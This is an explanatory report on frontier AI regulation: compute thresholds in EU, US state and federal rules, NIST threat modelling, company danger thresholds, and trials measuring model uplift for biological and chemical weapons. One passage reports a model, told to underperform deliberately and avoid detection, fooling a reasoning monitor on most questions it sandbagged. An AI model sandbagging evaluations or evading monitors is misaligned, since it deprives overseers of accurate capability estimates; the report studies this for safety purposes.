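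The second question is whether the model poses systemic risk. If it does, the provider must test it for dangerous capabilities. The Act, as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification.

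### A worked example

Developers often estimate training compute with a rough formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters.

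Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). Then:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

This is nearly five times the EU threshold and just under half of California's. The company can check the result against its hardware. If it used 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at an average of 40% of that speed, the run should have taken about 69 days. An official who doubts the company's token count can make the same check from its computing bills.

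The company then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. The total is now 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | After the first training run (4.8 × 10^25) | After reinforcement learning (1.08 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California | Model below the line | Frontier model |
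| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Model below the line | Frontier model |
| Order 14110, had it survived | Below the reporting line | Above it, if later training counted |
| Order 14409 | The company cannot tell | The company cannot tell |

The state laws may apply earlier than the table shows. California and New York count a developer as a frontier developer once it has started training and *intends* to use enough compute. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the outset, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day. In Europe the extra training makes no difference because later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

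The 6 × 10^25 figure is also harder to calculate than the first, because in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts, which takes computation even if the developer trains on only a few. The state laws don't specify whether that computation counts. A recital in the EU Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data. A company near a threshold would be wise to count all computation and keep the records.

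The answer could also change if a different company did the second stage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 4.8 × 10^25 is 1.6 × 10^25, so the second company would easily qualify as a provider. If the original model had systemic risk and the company didn't know its training compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 instead, according to the law firm Freshfields.

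California's text is less clear on this. The finished model seems to pass 10^26, because the total includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used", and neither company used that much alone. On that reading, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A regulator might well reject it, but the definition does not plainly rule it out.

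### The threshold that developers cannot calculate

This arithmetic doesn't help with Order 14409, whose threshold depends on the NSA's classified benchmark. A company outside the process doesn't know the benchmark's tasks, the score that meets the threshold, or how much time and which tools the testers give the model. It can't infer the result from training compute either. The model in the example could meet the threshold with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, while a rival's model trained with three times as many could fall short if its developer had trained it mostly for other kinds of tasks.

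There are probably good reasons for the secrecy. If developers knew the tasks, they could train for or around them, and attackers might learn from a published threshold what the NSA finds hard to defend against. But because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't check whether officials treat two companies alike, or notice if the threshold changes.

The White House order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the answer may come without much explanation. Strong results on a developer's own cyber tests are a good reason to ask early.

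### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI found that language models improve fairly predictably as their size, data and compute grow. Gupta and Reddie, who oppose compute thresholds, say this work gave governments a single number to stand for how advanced a model is. Officials can trace chips and data centres much more easily than they can observe intentions and eventual uses.

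The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but favours it because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission may also consider benchmarks in future.

Another advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can check a planned model against it before training starts, so they can hire evaluators and plan safeguards in advance. They can run a capability test only once they have a model, and by then they have spent the money on training and may already be using the model internally.

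Gupta and Reddie reply that a proxy tends to become the target. If the company in the example cut its reinforcement learning from 6 × 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^25, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25 and the model would fall outside all three state laws, though it would probably be almost as capable.

They also point out that a compute line misses harmful systems below it and catches harmless ones above it. One of their examples of efficient training is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer used chips that complied with American export controls. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for R1's base model. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU line and about a thirtieth of California's, yet R1 was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025.

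This is a strong objection to treating compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using compute to decide who has to look for danger, which is mostly how these laws use it. In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to assess the model and publish information about it, but can still release it. A harmless model above the threshold therefore only creates some paperwork for its developer. The serious problem is a dangerous model below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

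### Models that compute thresholds miss

*Distilled models* are the clearest case. A developer distils a large model by training a smaller one on its output, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the company in the example distils its model into one with 20 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^24, which is about a ninetieth of the larger model's training compute and far below the state and systemic-risk thresholds. The small model will usually be weaker, but it may keep the skill that worries governments.

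New York's original definition included distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition omits that clause, and JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that California's law never had one. The rule on later training probably doesn't cover distilled models either, since a distilled model is normally a new model rather than a modification of the old one. The European Commission could still designate a distilled model because of its capabilities.

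*Extra computation at the time of use* also doesn't count under the state definitions. A model can often solve harder problems if the user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts. Each token the example model produces takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, so 100 million tokens of work on one difficult target would take about 4 × 10^19 operations. That is less than a millionth of the computation used in the first training run, but it could decide whether an attack on a computer network succeeds. The model's legal status would be the same whether a user spent ten dollars or ten thousand. A capability test can account for this if the testers spend as much as a serious attacker would.

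*Small biological models* are outside the current rules because of their type as well as their size. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. Its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twenty times the threshold Order 14110 set for biological models. That is far below the state laws' threshold of 10^26, but even a much larger version might not count, because those laws also require broad training data and a general design. The EU guidelines use language or image generation as a criterion, and Order 14409 covers only cyber capability.

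Compute would be a poor guide to the danger of such a model in any case. Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and that choice probably affects the risk more than the amount of compute they used.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Fixed compute thresholds cover more models each year as chips improve and budgets grow. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is lower, so the increase is coming sooner there. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

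Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. More efficient training is an argument for lowering it, since a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model.

The Commission has to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the priorities for that year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. Developers can check the current figure on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

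By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if a rule will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria are easier to meet with a compute threshold than with a capability test, and outsiders could not verify the result of a classified test.

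## Describing the threat and setting a danger threshold

A model covered by one of these rules may still be harmless. To find out, its developer has to describe who might misuse it and how, then decide how much help the model could give them before it counts as dangerous.

NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline on misuse, is the fullest American guidance on describing the threat and setting a danger threshold. NIST does not appear to have finalised it, and the second public draft, from January 2025, is still the latest version. The institute cited three authorities for the work. Order 14110 and Memorandum 25 are no longer in force, but the third authority is a statute, the National AI Initiative Act.

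CAISI has since published narrower drafts, including NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026) on automated benchmarks and the November 2026 draft on uplift. Both deal with measurement, so a developer who wants guidance on the whole process still has to use the older document.

### The procedure in NIST AI 800-1

Before training a model, the developer collects evidence of how people have misused *proxy models* (models already in use with capabilities similar to those it expects the new one to have). It then lists *threat profiles*, each describing one way someone could use the new model to cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. If the forecast is uncertain, the institute suggests testing more often during training.

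The developer next matches each worrying capability to the safeguards it would need, and plans what to do if tests show those safeguards are too weak. It should also consider whether anyone, including its own staff, might steal the model. If a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the institute advises building it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and stopping if the risk becomes too high.

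Developers start with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If the results are unclear or worrying, they move on to slower, more expensive and more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. A serious attacker may still have more time and money than the testers, so the developer has to allow for that when interpreting the results.

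Before release, the developer estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, the developer can delay the release or give access to fewer people. Attackers keep learning after release, so the institute also suggests a *margin of safety* between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model poses in use. The margin should be larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain.

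After release, the developer watches for misuse, rehearses its response and rewards outsiders who report problems. It also publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, though it may share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

Two appendices apply the guideline to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. The main text and its table of safeguards also show how the two fields differ. For biology, the institute suggests that developers leave some biological sequence data out of training and work with scientists to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It also warns that developers may lack access to the experts they need, because governments and laboratories closely guard some of the relevant knowledge. For cyber misuse, developers can release the model first to security professionals, who can use it to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.

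An official who wants to check a developer's work can ask for the records that the institute recommends keeping at each stage. Two especially useful records explain why the threat profiles cover a wide enough range of threats and why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable. The draft gives no figure for acceptable risk. Developers are to judge it against "organizational risk tolerances", which in practice are their own.

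### Building a threat scenario

A threat profile describes the attacker, the harmful task, how the model helps and how the harm comes about. The developer also has to break the attack into a chain of steps and judge how much the model matters at each one.

In an invented example, three criminals with ordinary programming skills have $50,000 and three months, and want to extort money from a regional hospital. They have to get into its network, disable important systems, collect the payment and avoid arrest. They can't find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, but a capable model might. The model would be much less useful for collecting the money. A good test for this scenario would therefore mainly measure how well the model finds flaws in similar software.

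The institute treats criminals and states as separate threat profiles, even when both use the same capability, because the model's effect depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with its own hackers could already find the flaw, so the model would mostly save it time, but the three criminals might be unable to attack without the model.

The scenario also needs a stated baseline, meaning the tools and information the attacker would have without the model. The institute's draft includes existing AI models in the baseline. That makes sense for measuring what one more release adds, but it can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose a company treats an increase of one percentage point in an attacker's chance of success as dangerous, and each new model adds half a point to the previous one. After six releases the chance has risen by three points, although no single release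 has reached the company's threshold.

A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives novices in biology and chemistry with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. But under a fixed baseline, a new model could count as dangerous even if withholding it would change nothing because attackers already have an equally good one.

### A worked example

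With a baseline in place, a developer can make a rough estimate of how much harm a model would add:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

All the figures in this table are invented. They count each death as $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators use.

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
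|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospital networks | 2,000 | 5% | 8% | $20 million | $1.2 billion |
| Novices attempt a biological attack | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| A small group attempts a chemical attack | 10 | 3% | 5% | $1 billion | $200 million |

On these figures, the developer should worry slightly more about hospitals than about biology. But serious biological attempts are so rare that the estimate of one every two years is very uncertain. If there were five a year, the added harm would be $10 billion and biology would rank far above the others. If there were one every twenty years, the added harm would be $100 million and biology would rank last. A tenfold error in this one input could therefore put biology at either the top or the bottom of the list.

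The estimate also depends on the baseline. If attackers can already download a model that gives novices a 0.25% chance of success, the new model adds only 0.05 percentage points, and the biological figure falls from $1 billion to $250 million.

The formula also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. This is doubtful for cyber, where one of the main worries is that attacks will become cheap. If the model doubled the attempts on hospitals to 4,000, successes would rise from 100 to 320 a year, and the added harm would be $4.4 billion.

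This sort of arithmetic is still useful for finding which assumption matters most, but much less useful for reaching a final judgement about the risk. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of catastrophe forecasts, urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind numbers that look precise. A developer could follow that advice by publishing a range for each input along with the total.

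### How companies word their thresholds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, describes tiers based on expected harm, with required safeguards for each. This approach has the advantage of making people state openly how much risk they will accept. But as the example shows, a model could change tier because someone revised a guess about terrorists.

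Most developers set their thresholds by capability instead. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that capability thresholds were a common element. The Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers fund, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the thresholds and the threat scenarios behind them vary between companies.

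OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a *Critical* one could open routes that have never existed. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, similarly distinguish known weapons from new ones.

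| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making and using known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | More capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support | Weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
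| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with some relevant training | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Any attacker | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws |
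| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Any attacker | Finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| EU Code of Practice tiers | The developer decides | The developer decides, in measurable terms |

The novice and expert thresholds correspond to different parts of the formula. Help for novices mainly raises the number of attempts and their chance of success, because many more people have a science degree than have run a weapons programme. Help for experts mainly raises the harm from each success. Despite the numbering, a model could reach CB-2 before CB-1. For example, a specialised biological model that only a trained scientist can operate might help experts a great deal and novices very little.

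The wording of companies' thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's refer to "significant" help and OpenAI's to "meaningful" help, and a tester can't work out from either word what result to look for. By contrast, Meta's first framework, from February 2025, applied its highest level only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that gave attackers the same help as a competitor's might never reach that level.

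Some developers' frameworks set no threshold for certain weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework put nuclear and radiological capabilities in a research category, for risks that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber and loss of control.

Under the EU Code, developers must define risk tiers for each of the four systemic risks they always have to assess. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. METR (2025) published a template for a framework that follows the Code. Its sample framework defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. That definition is nearly circular, and a developer still has to fill it in with test results.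 METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so officials shouldn't treat a completed template as proof of safety.

### Turning a threshold into a test

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to replace words like "significant" with a procedure. They begin with what they consider the main requirements in company frameworks: the user must be a non-expert, the model must give expert-level instruction and material uplift, and the user must be able to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon's threshold is worded similarly.

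For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a non-expert is someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but has not completed a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons, a non-expert can have taken at most two courses, and there is no minimum. Every scenario involves an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants receive a fictional attacker's life history, motives, weapon and target, and plan the remaining steps on paper.

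The participants work in three groups. The first group plans with only a search engine and other public tools on the first day, then revises its plans with the model on the second. The second group plans with public tools and then stops. The third group has the model from the start. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group produced them, scoring each step for accuracy and completeness and estimating its chance of success.

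The design gives two measures. *Generative uplift* is the difference between plans written with the model and plans written without it. *Revisionist uplift* is how much the first group's plans improved on the second day. The second measure is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a plan when they return to it the next day, and the design can't separate that improvement from the model's help.

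The researchers found that plans written with the model were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's for the quality of their instructions, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on which part of it a company emphasises. A threshold based on the quality of the instructions would be crossed in more cases than one based on what users gained over using a search engine.

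The radiological result is also awkward for the companies whose frameworks set no threshold for radiological weapons, and for the White House, which had cancelled the published mandate for radiological testing the month before. However, Gupta and colleagues tested a model under controlled conditions before release and used the results to decide on safeguards, so the finding does not describe a product on the market. A written plan also leaves out the handling of real material, where many plots would fail.

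### Who should set the thresholds

AI companies currently set the danger thresholds themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)*, from a research workshop, describes their frameworks as industry-led attempts to define the capabilities that trigger action, such as a pause in deployment. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The US government has set only one threshold for frontier models, the cyber benchmark under Order 14409, and it is classified.

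One objection to companies setting their own danger thresholds is that a company loses money when its model crosses one. It can also change the threshold. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls, found that even the best-performing companies lacked independent oversight.

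By the autumn of 2026 this complaint had spread well beyond campaigners. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Congress to have the government set binding standards. Experts advising Governor Newsom made a similar recommendation for California in November (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) began its list of gaps with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

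*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper that circulated in Washington in November, contains the most specific plan for official thresholds. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level. Defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

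This scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories, but the comparison is not very close. The department can sort a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model's ability to help a novice can't be measured as directly, and results depend on the baseline, the testers' skill and the tools they give the model. The author leaves the agencies to define the levels, which is the hardest part of the work. Six months also looks optimistic, since NIST AI 800-1, which sets no levels, was still a draft after twenty-two months.

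These difficulties are part of the case for leaving thresholds to developers, who know their models best and can change a bad test quickly. An official scale could keep a bad test in use for years. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than government does, and that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework accepts a role for government but calls for standards that officials can update and that don't create needless barriers for start-ups.

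This is a good argument for letting developers help design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people who would bear that risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Developers also do not always know more than the government, which holds information about nuclear weapons, and about some chemical and biological weapons, that developers are not allowed to see.

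ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would let developers keep writing their own frameworks but hold them to minimum federal standards. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November and included mandatory safety thresholds in an outline for legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

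It is easier to agree on a limit of 50 casualties than on the corresponding test score. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's proposals on this point. It found them much more detailed on overriding state law than on threshold definitions or methods of measurement.

Congress may take up the question in 2027. Members of both parties support bills that would require the most advanced developers to have a risk-based framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless such a law also set the thresholds or authorized an agency to set them, each company could keep choosing its own.

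## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Testers cannot safely or legally ask volunteers to make biological or chemical weapons to see whether a model helps them. They instead use substitutes, from exam questions to harmless laboratory work, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

### Five kinds of test

The table runs from the cheapest kind of test to the most informative.

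| Kind of test | What testers do | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Put a set of questions with fixed answers to the model | Whether the model has a specialist's knowledge | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Graded long answers | Ask the model to write or correct a procedure, then mark it | Whether the model can put steps together and find errors | Practical handling, and errors the markers miss |
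| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists question the model at length | How good its judgement is on a realistic problem | What a novice would get from it |
| Controlled trial on paper | Give some people the model and others only the internet, then grade their plans | Uplift in planning | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trial | Make the same comparison with practical work on harmless materials | Uplift in hands-on work | Getting the materials, avoiding detection and using the weapon |

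The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, is a widely used set of 322 knowledge questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. Biology novices scored 28% with the help of models, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices seem to have scored much lower with a model's help than the model would have scored alone, but the comparison is rough because they may have had older models.

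Written answers are harder to guess. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model reads about a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added and has to explain how to fix it.

Expert red-teaming is closer to a real project, but it depends on very few people. Anthropic relied heavily on it to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, and may have used fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts also know what to ask and notice wrong answers, so their sessions don't show how a novice would do.

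A laboratory trial can cost less than a set of test questions. A researcher who helped run the largest trial put its cost at $1.9 million, and estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both sets of biology questions (METR, 2026). Developers can rerun a set of questions on each new model, but within months models often become too capable for the questions to test them well.

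Time is the bigger obstacle. A team of four needed more than a year to complete the trial, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

### What a low score can rule out

A low score on a question-answering test is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Answering questions is only a small part of making a weapon, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to guide anyone through the rest. But a model that answers well may still be of little use to someone without equipment, patience or practical skill.

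Developers could once rely on these tests to rule out danger, because their models scored below experts. In early 2025, however, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, and METR notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The tests now can't show whether a model is dangerous, which is largely why companies describe their safeguards as precautionary.

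A low score is also reassuring only if it reflects the model's best performance, which refusals can hide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), against an expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%). Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so it could be below or above the expert baseline.

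A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so.

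Testers may also give the model too few tokens. Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens for a biological design task, which cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices, and compared it with people who had two to three hours. Paying a researcher for those hours would cost several times as much.

### The laboratory trial

Trials with people can also miss an effect because they have too few participants. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the best evidence so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies were rare, and the pilots among them had ten or fewer participants.

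Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

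The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

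| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The main result therefore depends on nine successes, and the groups differ by only one. Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which would suggest that the models slightly lowered the chance of success, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's success rate is held at 6.6%, that range corresponds to between about one and about thirteen successes among the 77 people with models.

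The trial also had a poor chance of detecting a moderate effect. The internet group's odds of success were 5 to 71. Doubling them gives 10 to 71, a success rate of about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

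The researchers had planned for an easier sequence, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately expected 12% and 27%, which was also much too high.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 could do it with a language model, with an interval of about 15 to 52. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

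The model group also made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase what novices could do in a laboratory, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, but an uplift of that size is well above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval.

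The study's conditions were easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process, but might have more than eight weeks and more practice with models. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one.

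### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show technique. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times, says producing a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells".

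Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. In the original data, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so most appeared to have failed during the lab work.

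According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right ones, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of these 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Some of the others might have failed in the lab even with a workable plan, so 41% is the highest success rate a group with perfect advice could have had, assuming the others were no more skilled.

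Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. A new trial might well find more uplift, although better advice is only part of what a novice needs. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives this argument some support. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But 144 of the 153 participants didn't complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

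### Trials on paper and on computers

Earlier trials tested only planning. In a RAND study published in January 2024, fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. The study used models from the summer of 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. A test of GPT-4 that OpenAI ran with 100 participants in the same period found at most a mild, statistically insignificant uplift, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

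The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers to have reported a trial with people. Each group in Anthropic's trial had eight to ten members, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Amazon's study, described in the previous section, was far larger, with 527 teams across four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material uplift for biological or chemical weapons, but they counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. In the chemical scenario, participants with the model improved the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding the police, by nearly enough to count. This strict rule guards against false alarms but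 can miss real help with only part of an attack.

Models help novices most when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave written questions to ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and programming tasks to 47 people with technical backgrounds. Across the study, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because Zhang's participants only needed correct answers, whereas Hong's also had to make the experiment work.

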